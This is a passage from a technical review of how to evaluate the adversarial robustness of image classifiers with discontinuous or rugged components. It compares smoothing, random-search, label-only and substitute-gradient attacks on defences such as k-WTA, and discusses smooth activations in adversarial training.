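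Two stronger versions of PGD from AutoAttack, which adjust their step size as they go and don't use smoothing, reduced accuracy to 35% and 28%. Pintor and colleagues then averaged over 2,000 noisy copies with σ = 8/255, increased the number of steps and kept the best image, which reduced accuracy to 9%. Better use of ordinary gradients could therefore account for up to 39 points of the 58-point fall. The last 19 points came from an attack that combined smoothing with more steps.

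The 9% robust accuracy was measured on only 100 images, so the figure for the full test set could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. It probably also overstates the network's robustness, because the attack's loss was still improving on 6% of the images when the run ended. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack failed on two of ten images, although an unlimited attacker can replace the image with one from another class.

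Pintor and colleagues describe their fix as averaging the loss over noisy copies of the input. An attacker would normally backpropagate through that average, which is equivalent to averaging the gradients. If Pintor and colleagues did this, their result shows that averaged gradients contain enough of the loss's overall trend to break most of k-WTA's robustness. But the SecML-Torch tutorial, which uses a k-WTA network that Pintor published, estimates the direction by finite differences, so it isn't certain that they averaged gradients here either.

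The tutorial attacks only five images, too few for a reliable measurement, but it illustrates the same mistake. Standard PGD left all five correctly classified, a version that keeps the best image left three, and the smoothing attack, using 300 copies per step, left one.

Yao and colleagues attacked k-WTA with an automated tool that searches over attack algorithms, loss functions and changes to the network. They removed NES from its options to see whether it could find a new attack. The tool still reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 2.31% at ε = 8/255, compared with 5.40% under the standard AutoAttack. Large-scale smoothing is therefore sufficient but not necessary to break k-WTA.

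Their tests at ε = 4/255 show more clearly how much computing time matters. AutoAttack left the adversarially trained k-WTA network with 64.9% accuracy. The automated tool lowered this only slightly, to 63.6%, when each attack was limited to at most three seconds per image. With a limit of 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%. The attack found under the longer limit took 38 hours to run on one graphics card, compared with 100 minutes for the one found under the shorter limit. A tester who stopped after the first search would have seen two methods agree closely, although both overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than 45 percentage points.

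### Sixteen copies against both deterministic defences

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested whether a smoothing attack that needs much less computation would work across six defences. Four were randomised, and the other two, k-WTA and the anti-adversary layer, were deterministic. All six used the same architecture within each experiment. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the much larger Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small collection of high-resolution photographs.

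The table compares ordinary PGD with WT-PGD, which used 16 noisy copies per step. The arrows show how smoothing changed robust accuracy for a given number of steps.

| Defence | Network and data | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 58.0% → 33.1% | 48.2% → 30.7% |
| k-WTA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 44.3% → 24.1% | 37.5% → 15.3% |
| k-WTA | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.2% → 46.1% | 51.3% → 34.4% |
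| k-WTA | Wide ResNet, Imagenette | 55.7% → 33.6% | 52.0% → 28.3% |
| Anti-adversary layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63.2% → 43.9% | 43.6% → 25.9% |
| Anti-adversary layer | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 47.9% → 29.6% | 43.6% → 21.2% |
| Anti-adversary layer | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.1% → 59.2% | 62.4% → 54.0% |
| Anti-adversary layer | Wide ResNet, Imagenette | 69.3% → 44.8% | 57.1% → 39.4% |

Smoothing lowered accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 8 to 25 points. The comparisons somewhat favour smoothing, though, because WT-PGD computes 16 times as many gradients as PGD for the same number of steps.

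A fairer test compares 10-step WT-PGD, which uses 160 gradients per image, with 100-step PGD, which uses 100. The smoothed attack is still stronger in seven of the eight rows. Against k-WTA, its advantage is 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Imagenette. The exception is the anti-adversary layer on CIFAR-10, where the smoothed attack left 43.9% accuracy and the longer unsmoothed one left 43.6%. Most of the effect against k-WTA therefore comes from using gradients from around the current image rather than from extra computation.

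On CIFAR-10, increasing the attack from 10 to 100 smoothed steps lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for k-WTA and by 18 points for the layer. The attack on k-WTA had almost stopped making progress, so more steps would probably not bring accuracy far below 30%, and the attack would need better directions instead. The attack on the layer was still improving quickly and may have been too short.

Eustratiadis and colleagues list k-WTA among the weaker defences that their attack broke "near completely". That seems too strong, since k-WTA kept 30.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack, a higher figure than four of the other five defences tested. The attack shows that ruggedness had inflated k-WTA's measured robustness, but it doesn't come close to eliminating that robustness.

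The figures for the anti-adversary layer need even more caution. Since adversarial examples for the base model usually carry over to the defended model, the two should have similar true robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Wide ResNet with the layer kept 76.1% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. One of the robustly trained CIFAR-100 networks in the layer's original paper reached only 59.4% on *clean* images. The base model was therefore probably trained in the ordinary way, and such networks have almost no robust accuracy. If so, nearly all of the 54.0% accuracy left by the strongest smoothed attack is due to obscurity, and an attacker would do better to ignore the layer and attack the base model.

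### Smoothing added to other attacks

Eustratiadis and colleagues also added smoothing to three other attacks. SI-NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are gradient attacks designed to be stronger and to transfer better between networks. SI-NI-FGSM uses an accelerated form of momentum, and VMI-FGSM uses variance tuning. ZOO is a black-box attack that estimates slopes for individual pixel values from differences in the network's scores. In the table, the CIFAR results are for ResNet-18 and the Imagenette results are for the Wide ResNet.

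| Attack | Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI-NI-FGSM | k-WTA | 55.3% → 43.0% | 49.4% → 38.0% | 57.9% → 46.5% |
| SI-NI-FGSM | Anti-adversary layer | 61.8% → 53.6% | 46.7% → 31.8% | 66.5% → 49.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | k-WTA | 46.9% → 38.9% | 37.2% → 27.6% | 46.6% → 38.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | Anti-adversary layer | 58.0% → 41.4% | 41.1% → 23.3% | 56.9% → 43.0% |
| ZOO | k-WTA | 70.2% → 64.5% | 55.2% → 43.2% | 70.1% → 53.7% |
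| ZOO | Anti-adversary layer | 74.1% → 66.5% | 52.7% → 42.3% | 77.9% → 60.6% |

Smoothing made every attack stronger, not just PGD. But none of the smoothed attacks in this table did as well as WT-PGD with 100 steps, even those that use gradients in more sophisticated ways.

ZOO was by far the weakest attack on CIFAR-10, where its smoothed version left k-WTA with 64.5% accuracy, more than ten steps of ordinary PGD left. This is poor evidence against using loss values, because ZOO ran for 100 steps and each step changed only a random selection of pixel values. It also compares the loss at pairs of nearby images, and if both lie on the same plateau, the difference in loss gives only the plateau's slope. A finite-difference attack with noise the size of ε changes all pixel values at once and samples the loss across many plateaus.

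In the sensitivity study of σ for WT-PGD, the best value was near 0.05 in every run, although random variation moved the smaller dips in the curve. Eustratiadis and colleagues then used 0.05 for every defence and dataset. Tuning σ for k-WTA or the anti-adversary layer might have given a stronger attack.

### Why one attack left 30.7% and the other 0.16%

The most obvious difference is the number of noisy copies. Over 100 steps, Tramèr and colleagues used two million evaluations per image and Eustratiadis and colleagues used 1,600, a factor of 1,250. If Tramèr and colleagues used only loss values, the difference in computing time is smaller, a factor of about 400, because a gradient takes roughly as long to compute as three loss evaluations.

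The other results on k-WTA fit this explanation. Pintor and colleagues used 2,000 copies, between the two extremes, and their 9% lies between the other two figures, but they also changed other parts of the attack. Yao and colleagues lowered accuracy by 46 points on one network just by allowing more time, but a longer time limit lets the search choose different algorithms as well as longer runs. None of these studies varied only the number of copies on a k-WTA network.

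The noise levels also differ, though probably not by enough to matter much. Eustratiadis and colleagues used a σ of 0.05, which is about 3/255 of the pixel range if they divided pixel values by their standard deviation (about 0.25 on CIFAR-10), or about 13/255 if they only scaled pixels to between 0 and 1. The 2020 attack used 8/255. All three are many times wider than the plateaus that Tramèr and colleagues plotted, so each should smooth over the jumps. No value in the σ study did better than 0.05, although the best value could differ with thousands of copies.

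The same uncertainty about scale could be more serious for ε, whose scale Eustratiadis and colleagues don't specify. If the 2022 limit of 8/255 also applied to normalised values, the attacker could change each pixel by only about 2/255 on the ordinary scale. Many more images would then stay correctly classified under any attack, which would help to explain the very high accuracies on CIFAR-100.

A third possible explanation for the gap is the gradient estimator. WT-PGD averages gradients, while the 2020 attack probably used finite differences. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* reports that the choice of estimator can dramatically change an attack's strength, even against classifiers that are already smooth. WT-PGD barely progresses on k-WTA between 10 and 100 steps, as one would expect if its directions had a persistent error or if it used too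 few samples. If Pintor and colleagues did average gradients, their 9% result means that the missing jumps can't explain the whole gap.

The attacks may also have returned different images. WT-PGD as published returns its final image, even if an earlier one fooled the network. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, this mistake weakened ordinary PGD by 23 points. It probably weakens a smoothed attack less, because its progress is steadier, but it could account for some of the 30.7%.

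Finally, the networks were probably not the same. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the designers' released models. Eustratiadis and colleagues say they retrained all their randomised models but don't say where their k-WTA networks came from. Their 48.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD is close to the 50.7% reported for the original adversarially trained network, so the two may be similar. Different training is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the 2020 attack reduced the accuracy of both a naturally trained and an adversarially trained k-WTA network to almost zero.

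Attack strength is thus the best-supported explanation, but the evidence can't yet separate the effect of more copies from that of a different estimator. To separate them, one could run both estimators on the same k-WTA network with 16, 2,000 and 20,000 copies, holding σ, ε and the number of steps fixed and keeping every image that fools the network. If accuracy levelled off well above zero under gradient averaging but kept falling under finite differences, the jumps that gradient averaging omits would be the cause. If accuracy approached zero under both, 16 copies were too few.

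## Attacks that do not use the network's own gradient

Finite-difference attacks estimate a slope from loss values, but an attacker can also do without one. A random search changes the image and keeps the change if it moves the scores toward a misclassification. A label-only attack uses only the predicted class. An attacker can also replace the discontinuous part of the network with a smooth substitute and then compute an ordinary gradient.

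| Attack | What the attacker needs | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search on scores | The class scores | Jumps are dense and spread through the network | Scores that are flat or very coarse |
| Label-only | The predicted label | Scores are flat, coarse or withheld | Many queries per image |
| Substitute gradient | The weights and the code | The jumps come from a known component | A poor substitute gives a poor direction |

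### How Square Attack works

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a random search that needs only the class scores. The search tries to reduce the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, until it is negative and the network misclassifies the image.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which moves every colour channel up or down by ε at random. It then repeats these steps:

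1. Take the side length h of a square from a fixed schedule.
2. Place the square at a random position in the image.
3. For each colour channel, choose plus or minus at random, and set all of that channel's values inside the square to their original values plus or minus ε.
4. Run the network on the result and compute the margin.
5. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
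6. Stop if the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

Every candidate changes every pixel value by the full ε, except where that would take the value outside the valid range. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have this form. They chose squares and stripes because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them.

The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as a gradient attack might reduce its step size. If the first square covers 80% of a CIFAR-10 image, its side is 29 pixels. The side falls to 20 pixels after 10 queries, 10 after 200, 5 after 2,000 and 4 after 4,000. A 4-pixel-wide square contains only 48 of the image's 3,072 values, so the late stages make small corrections to the rough perturbation built in the early stages.

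### Why jumps do not stop a random search

Square Attack compares the margins of two images, so it doesn't matter whether the loss between them is smooth. In the k-WTA layer with values (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5), the derivative with respect to the third value was zero, but raising that value by 0.02 moved the output by 6.02. PGD never tries that change because the derivative is zero. A random search that happens to try it measures the full jump and keeps the change if it lowers the margin.

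The attacker also benefits because the defence is deterministic. The same image always gets the same scores, so one query per candidate is enough. Against randomised defences, Croce and Hein (2020) had to average 20 forward passes before accepting a change (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*).

A rugged surface can still slow the search. If the margin is a gradual trend plus random-looking fluctuations, the best image found after many tries probably has a low margin partly because of a lucky fluctuation. Among 1,000 candidates that differ only by independent Gaussian fluctuations, the lowest margin is about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. The attack will then discard a later candidate that has a slightly better trend but only an average fluctuation. More queries and fresh starts should therefore help more against a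 rugged network than against a smooth one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a version of random search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, but they assume a smooth loss and no limit on the perturbation. Neither assumption holds for an attack on k-WTA, so the case for using Square Attack against it is experimental.

"Square Attack: a query-efficient black-box adversarial attack via random search" describes the attack as unaffected by gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. This claim is too strong for the anti-adversary layer, whose scores are so nearly flat that the search has little basis for choosing between candidate inputs. Jumps in the scores hinder the search much less than this flatness does.

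### AutoAttack's result on k-WTA

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, with ε = 0.031 on a k-WTA DenseNet-121 for CIFAR-10 that Xiao and colleagues had released. The network's clean accuracy of 79.3% suggests that it was adversarially trained, since naturally trained k-WTA networks do considerably better on clean images.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.28% |
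| Robust accuracy reported by the designers | 52.4% |
| FAB, targeted version | 79.28% |
| Adaptive PGD, cross-entropy loss | 39.99% |
| Adaptive PGD, targeted DLR loss | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four attacks together | 18.50% |

The DLR loss is a ratio of score differences, so its gradient does not vanish just because the network's scores are very large. It improved on cross-entropy by about 8 points here, but Square Attack was another 12 points stronger. Of the 10,000 test images, the three gradient attacks together succeeded on only 194 where Square Attack had failed. The often-quoted figure of 19% for AutoAttack on k-WTA is therefore almost entirely due to Square Attack, the only component that uses no gradients.

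FAB fails completely because it relies on a linear approximation of the network near the current image. It uses this approximation to predict where the decision boundary is, then moves the image there. On a k-WTA plateau, the approximation is valid only over a tiny distance, so the predicted boundary can be far from any real one.

Croce and Hein tested 31 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞ limits, and Square Attack beat all the gradient attacks only on the k-WTA network. That result is a strong warning sign on CIFAR-10, but it would be weaker evidence on MNIST, where Square Attack beat the other attacks on eight of nine networks, including some with ordinary adversarial training.

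The 18.5% accuracy figure was still too high. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten random restarts, up to 20 times as many queries as before, accuracy fell to 8.0%. They used 500 images, so the figure for the whole test set is probably between 6% and 11%. The fall is consistent with the idea that lucky fluctuations hold back a short search. But the longer run also had time to reach smaller squares, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

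The 18.5% result is also specific to this network. Yao and colleagues measured 5.4% with AutoAttack on an adversarially trained k-WTA ResNet-18 at almost the same ε. They also report a similar figure, 19.8%, but for a network without adversarial training at ε = 4/255. Their automated tool lowered the 19.8% to 11.1% with an attack that took 22 minutes instead of 49. They credit better loss functions for the improvement.

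Square Attack is a good first test for a network with jumps, because it needs no knowledge of the defence and takes little compute. It shouldn't be the only test, because a CIFAR-10 network with a different defence kept 71.4% accuracy under Square Attack but only 0.5% under a gradient attack.

### Label-only attacks

A label-only attack, also called a decision-based attack, can't start from the clean image and improve gradually, because the label usually stays the same for small changes. It starts instead from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as a photograph from another class, and brings it closer to the clean image. A common design works like this:

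1. Search along the line between the two images for a point where the label changes. Test the midpoint, keep the half with a wrong label at one end and the right label at the other, and repeat.
2. Make many slightly noisy copies of the misclassified image at that point and read the label of each.
3. Average the noise vectors, with a plus sign for copies that the network gets wrong and a minus sign for those it gets right. The average points away from the region of right answers.
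4. Take a step in that direction, then search again along the line back to the clean image.
5. Stop when the network misclassifies an image within ε of the clean one.

The line search is cheap. Ten queries reduce an initial gap of 1 to about 0.001. Most of the queries go into finding the direction. If the decision boundary is flat around the current point, the cosine between the estimated and true directions with n labels in d dimensions is about

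1 / √(1 + (π/2) · d/n).

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 0.14 with 100 labels, 0.41 with 1,000 and 0.82 with 10,000. Twenty rounds with 1,000 labels each would take about 20,000 queries per image, or 200 million for the full test set. A tester would normally use a few hundred images.

Access to scores reduces the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient less than one might expect. On a linear loss, a finite-difference estimate from 1,000 queries, arranged as 500 opposite pairs, has a cosine of about 0.37 with the true gradient. The label-only attacker's main disadvantage is having to start far from the original input and return to the decision boundary after each step, because labels give almost no information away from the boundary.

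On a rugged network, the boundary may be broken into small patches of right and wrong answers. The line search still ends at a misclassified image, because it always keeps a wrong label at one end, but that image may lie in a tiny patch that isn't typical of its surroundings. The noise in step 2 therefore has to be wide enough to cover many patches. The weighted average then estimates the gradient of the smoothed error rate, which exists however ragged the boundary is. If the line search ends at a misclassified image within ε of the original, the attack has already succeeded.

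Another design suits the ℓ∞ norm better. The attacker chooses a plus or minus sign for every pixel value and finds how far the image must move in that direction before the label changes. The attacker then flips the signs in one block and queries a point along the new direction, slightly closer to the original image than the shortest distance found so far. If the network misclassifies that point, the new pattern is better, and the attacker runs a full line search along it. Otherwise, the attempt has used only one query.

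Tramèr and colleagues argue that even label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge. A label-only attack that stops early leaves its best image outside the allowed set, and the tester then counts the clean image as robust. It therefore helps to record how the distance between the two images shrinks during the attack. If it is still falling when the queries run out, the resulting accuracy mostly reflects the query limit.

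### Substitute gradients

A white-box attacker who knows which component causes the trouble can often avoid a search by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let r be the awkward component and F the loss as a function of its output, so that the full loss is F(r(x)). The steps are:

1. Choose a differentiable function g that behaves roughly like r.
2. Run the real network on x to get r(x) and the loss F(r(x)).
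3. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of r in the usual way, which gives ∇F at r(x).
4. Multiply by the derivative of g at x, where ordinary backpropagation would use the derivative of r.
5. Use the result in PGD or another gradient attack, and check success on the real network.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1, and the loss is 2u², where u is the rounded value. At x = 0.62, the network receives 0.6 and the loss is 0.72. The slope of the loss at 0.6 is 2.4, but the slope of the rounding is zero, so the gradient with respect to x is zero and PGD does not change x. If the attacker replaces the rounding with the identity function g(x) = x only when computing the gradient, the gradient becomes 2.4, because the derivative of g is 1. PGD then raises x to 0.651, the network receives 0.7, and the loss rises to 0.98.

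PGD must keep the unrounded image between steps. One step of 0.01 moves a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63, which still rounds to 0.6, but three such steps move it to 0.65, which can round to 0.7.

Rounding only slightly weakens an attack that adds up small effects over thousands of pixels. A change of 0.031 moves only about 31% of pixel values up a level, but those values move by 0.1, more than three times as far as the attacker pushed them. If pixel values are spread evenly between thresholds, the average movement is 0.31 · 0.1 = 0.031, the same as without rounding.

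If we add uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to x before rounding, the average rounded value is exactly x. The identity that BPDA substitutes for rounding is therefore the smoothed version of rounding, and BPDA gets the slope of this smoothed version without sampling.

### Thermometer encoding and choosing the substitute

Buckman, Roy and colleagues introduced thermometer encoding in 2018, and Athalye and colleagues soon broke it with BPDA. Yao and colleagues later used the same encoding to show how much the attack depends on which function replaces the encoding in the backward pass. They attacked a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255 with 50 steps of adaptive PGD, changing only the substitute function between attacks. They used two convolutional substitutes, both fitted to the real encoding.

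| Substitute in the backward pass | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5% |
| Convolution with a 1 × 1 kernel | 8.9% |
| Two convolutional layers with ReLU between them | 3.7% |

The third substitute did best, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the encoding being non-linear. A pixel value of 0.66 is close to the thresholds at 0.6 and 0.7 but far from the one at 0.1, so a small change can't flip the digit for 0.1. A linear substitute gives each digit the same slope at every pixel value, even where the attacker can't flip the digit, while a non-linear one can concentrate the slope near the digit's threshold.

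For a defence based on JPEG compression, the identity was the best substitute in their tests, ahead of more flexible fitted networks. They attribute this to the networks overfitting on limited data. The full AutoAttack, which they extended with BPDA, reduced the thermometer-encoded network's accuracy to 2.3%. Without BPDA, they note, all the gradient-based attacks would have failed on it, so a tester who ran the standard version might have mistaken a missing gradient for robustness.

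If a component's output has the same shape as its input, the attacker can also remove it while searching for adversarial examples and restore it to test them. Yao and colleagues' tool did this with a defence that combined JPEG compression with a distortion of the network's output scores. Under AutoAttack, the base network had 5.2% accuracy and the defended network had 15.3%. When the tool removed the score distortion during the search, the defended network's accuracy also fell to 5.2%.

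Removing the anti-adversary layer is also a better choice for the attacker than using BPDA. Ordinary backpropagation already treats the layer's shift as a constant, so BPDA with the identity as a substitute would produce the same misleading gradient.

### Is there a smooth substitute for k-WTA?

k-WTA is harder to remove or replace, because it appears in every layer and the network's weights depend on it. Xiao and colleagues expected a substitute's errors to build up across layers, while Tramèr and colleagues left the question open.

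For a single layer, it is easy to write one down. Instead of keeping or dropping each value, multiply it by a weight between 0 and 1:

sⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(yⱼ − t)/τ))

The cut-off t is set so that the weights add up to k, and the layer outputs yⱼ · sⱼ. The number τ controls how gradual the change from loser to winner is. As τ approaches zero, the function approaches k-WTA.

Such a soft top-k function includes the competition between units, which the network's own gradient omits. For the values (3, 2, 1.99, 0.5) with k = 2 and output weights (1, 2, 1, 0), averaging gradients over noise with σ = 0.1 gave a slope of +0.47 for the third value, while the true slope of the smoothed output was about −5.1. The soft top-k with τ = 0.1 gives about −2.0. This has the right sign because raising the third value also raises the cut-off, which reduces the soft top-k's weight on the second value, whose output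 weight is larger.

Xiao and colleagues' argument about accumulating errors is weaker than it looks, because BPDA uses the real k-WTA function in the forward pass. Each layer therefore selects the real winners and passes no approximation error to the next. Errors can still build up in the backward pass. Each layer's substitute slope describes the average effect of small changes in that layer, but the layers after it jump as well, so the product of these slopes need not equal the slope of the whole network's smoothed loss.

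The automated attacks by Yao and colleagues don't resolve this question. Their tool could remove layers or use any of the three substitutes in the table above, but none of these is designed to compute a cut-off across a whole layer. They credit their improvements on k-WTA to better loss functions, not to changes in the network. The question is less urgent for a tester, though, because their results show that an attacker can break k-WTA without a smooth substitute.

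A direct test would attack the adversarially trained ResNet-18 using the soft top-k in every backward pass, with several values of τ. Smoothing had reduced this network's accuracy to 0.16%, so adversarial examples are known to exist for nearly all the images. If the soft top-k attack reduced accuracy to a similar level, it would replace 20,000 evaluations per step with one forward and one backward pass. If accuracy stayed high, we would know that the soft top-k was an inadequate substitute.

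Tramèr and colleagues also suggest attacking a less sparse version of the network and transferring the resulting adversarial examples to the original. Since the designers had lowered γ gradually from 0.2 to 0.1, an attacker with the weights could try raising it again and retraining briefly. The two networks might then be much more alike than networks trained from different starting weights, between which transfer attacks had worked poorly.

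### Binarised networks and sign activations

The same problem arises in networks designed for efficiency rather than robustness. A sign activation outputs +1 for a positive input and −1 for a negative one, and a binarised network may also restrict its weights to +1 and −1. Each unit's output is constant except for one jump, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and its failure to change the image may be mistaken for robustness.

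Training such a network by gradient descent already requires a substitute derivative, and an attacker can start with the same idea. If we add uniform noise between −a and a to the input y, the average output of the sign function is y/a for |y| < a, so the substitute derivative is 1/a in that range and zero outside it.

The best window for an attack may differ from the best one for training. An attacker wants a slope for the units that an allowed perturbation can flip. For example, a first-layer unit might have 27 inputs, one for each value in a 3 × 3 patch with three colours, and weights of +1 or −1. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change the unit's weighted sum by at most 27 · 0.031, or about 0.85. A window of a = 0.1 would miss most of the units within reach, while a = 5 would give a slope to many units that the attacker can't flip.

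A narrow window is a bigger problem in a deeper network. If 12% of units lie inside the window in each of ten layers, and the layers are independent, the chance that a given path through the network carries any gradient is less than one in a billion. With 68% inside the window, the chance is about 2%. The network has very many paths, so the total gradient may still be nonzero, but its direction can depend heavily on a. An attacker should therefore try several widths, and perhaps a different one for each layer.

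Random search avoids this choice but can stall if the final scores are also discrete, because many different images can then have exactly the same margin. Square Attack accepts a candidate only if the margin falls, so it rejects every tie. Accepting ties would let it drift across a plateau of equal margins until it found an edge. A white-box attacker can also compute a finer score from the values just before the last sign function.

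### Spiking networks

The units of a spiking network either fire or stay silent at each of several time steps. In a simple version, a unit adds its current input I to a stored potential u. If u reaches a threshold θ, the unit fires and resets u to zero. Some units also leak, keeping only a fraction of u from one step to the next. If the network encodes the image without random draws, the process is deterministic.

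Suppose θ = 1, there is no leak, and the input is the same at each of four steps. With an input of 0.4, the potential is 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 over the first three steps, then 0.4 after the reset, so the unit fires once. With an input of 0.5, the potential reaches 1.0 at the second and fourth steps, so the unit fires twice. The spike count stays at one as the input rises from 0.4 to just below 0.5, then jumps to two at 0.5.

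As with sign activations, the exact derivative of a spike is zero almost everywhere, so both training and gradient attacks use a surrogate gradient. One choice is a constant slope of 1/(2a) when the potential is within a distance a of the threshold, and zero otherwise. At an input of 0.4, the potentials closest to the threshold are 0.8 and 1.2. If a = 0.1, neither falls in this range, so an attacker concludes that the input has no effect. If a = 0.25, both do, and the attacker gets a positive slope. The network is the same in both cases, so any difference in measured robustness comes from the attack.

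The gradient can also shrink across time steps. If a unit keeps half of its potential at each step, an input at the first step contributes only an eighth as much to the potential at the fourth, even without a reset. The gradient is also multiplied by the surrogate slope at each spike. When the attacker traces it through many spikes across time and several layers, it can vanish if the surrogate is too narrow or explode if the surrogate is too steep.

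A robust accuracy measured with one surrogate is therefore an upper bound that depends on that surrogate. Designers often have a surrogate at hand from training, but an attacker need not use it. A fair test would vary both the shape and the width of the surrogate and count an image as robust only if the attack fails with every version. Varying only the width could miss a problem with how the attack handles the reset, which some implementations backpropagate through and others treat as a constant.

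Gradient-free attacks are also a useful check on spiking networks, although the output can be even coarser than in a binarised network. If the network scores each class by counting spikes over four time steps, every score is a whole number from 0 to 4, and the margin has only nine possible values. Square Attack would then receive little more information than a label-only attack. A white-box attacker can get a much finer score by reading the potentials of the output units. If the image encoding is random, the attacker also needs to average over repeated runs, because a lower margin on a single run may be due to chance.

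## What happens when a rugged network is adversarially trained

A rugged architecture might still be useful if it added to the benefit of adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues claimed that k-WTA does, because their adversarially trained k-WTA network had 50.7% robust accuracy, compared with 43.6% for its ReLU counterpart. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the k-WTA figure to 0.16% with a smoothing attack and concluded that k-WTA makes adversarial training worse, an effect that earlier researchers had seen with thermometer encoding. Tramèr and colleagues list three of the thirteen defences they broke as examples of training against too weak an attack.

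### How the inner attack fails

Adversarial training minimises the loss at the inputs its inner attack finds, which may be well below the loss at the worst allowed inputs. In terms of obscurity, the gap between true and measured risk that Uesato and colleagues defined:

training loss = worst-case loss − obscurity to the training attack

The optimiser can reduce the training loss by lowering the worst-case loss or by raising the obscurity, which is the gap between the worst-case loss and the loss the attack finds. The training loss alone does not show which has happened. PGD with several steps usually gets close to the worst case on a ReLU network, so there is little obscurity at the start of training, whereas a k-WTA network starts with a lot.

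Xiao and colleagues trained with eight PGD steps, so each step has to change a pixel value by about 0.004 for the attack to get from the clean image to the edge of the allowed set. The network's output can flip within a change of about 0.001, so the gradient is out of date after roughly a quarter of a step. The attack still reaches the edge, but its endpoint depends partly on chance. The weight update then lowers the loss at that point. Over many epochs, the network learns to resist the kind of image that a short PGD run produces, but images that only a wider search would find rarely enter the training data.

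The measured accuracies fit this account. Adversarial training raised the k-WTA network's accuracy under 40-step PGD from 13.3% to 51.4%, but under the smoothing attack only from 0% to 0.16%. Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss surface after adversarial training and found that the range of loss values had shrunk but the surface "remains spiky". Their plots cover only the gradient direction and one random direction, so they can't show whether the loss also fell in the directions an attacker finds by smoothing.

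Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points, so the perturbed images were hard enough to affect what the network learned. It may also have added a little real robustness to smaller perturbations. At ε = 4/255, the automated attacks of Yao and colleagues left 17.7% accuracy with adversarial training and 11.1% without it, although the two networks faced different attacks.

The fluctuations themselves may also create adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues suspected. A stronger inner attack would then find these examples, but the network might be unable to remove them without making its jumps smaller. The 0.16% figure is compatible with either this explanation or a weak inner attack.

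### Smooth adversarial training

In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and made the network smoother. Adversarial training uses gradients twice, to construct the attack and to update the weights. They argued that ReLU degrades both gradients because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on ImageNet with a single attack step per image and ε = 4/255, then tested it with 200 steps of PGD. To isolate the effect of the gradients, they first used BPDA during training, keeping ReLU in every forward pass and replacing its slope in the backward pass with the smooth function 1 / (1 + exp(−10x)).

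| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Inner attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

The better inner attack accounts for 1.5 points of the gain, and better weight updates account for 2.8. More computation didn't produce the same gain. A second attack step per image added only 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points while raising clean accuracy by 2.6.

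Using smooth activations in the forward pass as well brought larger gains. Parametric Softplus, whose slope Xie and colleagues had borrowed, reached 38.7% robust accuracy. SiLU (also called Swish), which is x / (1 + exp(−x)), reached 42.3% with a clean accuracy of 69.7%. Because SiLU also differs from ReLU in responding to negative inputs, they designed a smooth function that is zero for those inputs. It still reached 40.3%. They also tested ELU, which is smooth at one setting of its parameter and has a kink at others. Robust accuracy fell from 41.1% at the smooth setting to 33.2% at the most kinked one they tried. A version of ELU without the kink lost at most 0.5 points over the same range.

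These gains don't appear to come from gradient obfuscation. The SiLU network's accuracy levelled off as the attack took more steps, from 43.7% at 10 steps to 42.7% at 50 and 42.3% at 200, and the attack succeeded completely at ε = 16/255. Xie and colleagues used only gradient attacks on ImageNet, but SiLU's smoother loss surface should make those attacks more effective, so any bias in the comparison probably favours ReLU.

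The results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. Under AutoAttack, the smooth activations Softplus and GELU gained 2.3 and 0.7 points over ReLU, but SiLU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points, which suggests that these networks had trouble fitting the training data. Xie and colleagues left the problem open, noting that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings.

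### Later work on activation functions

Using smooth activations became standard advice for adversarial training. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists smooth replacements for ReLU among the ways to improve the method, and *MeanSparse* (2024) cites further work in which activations with lower curvature gave more robustness.

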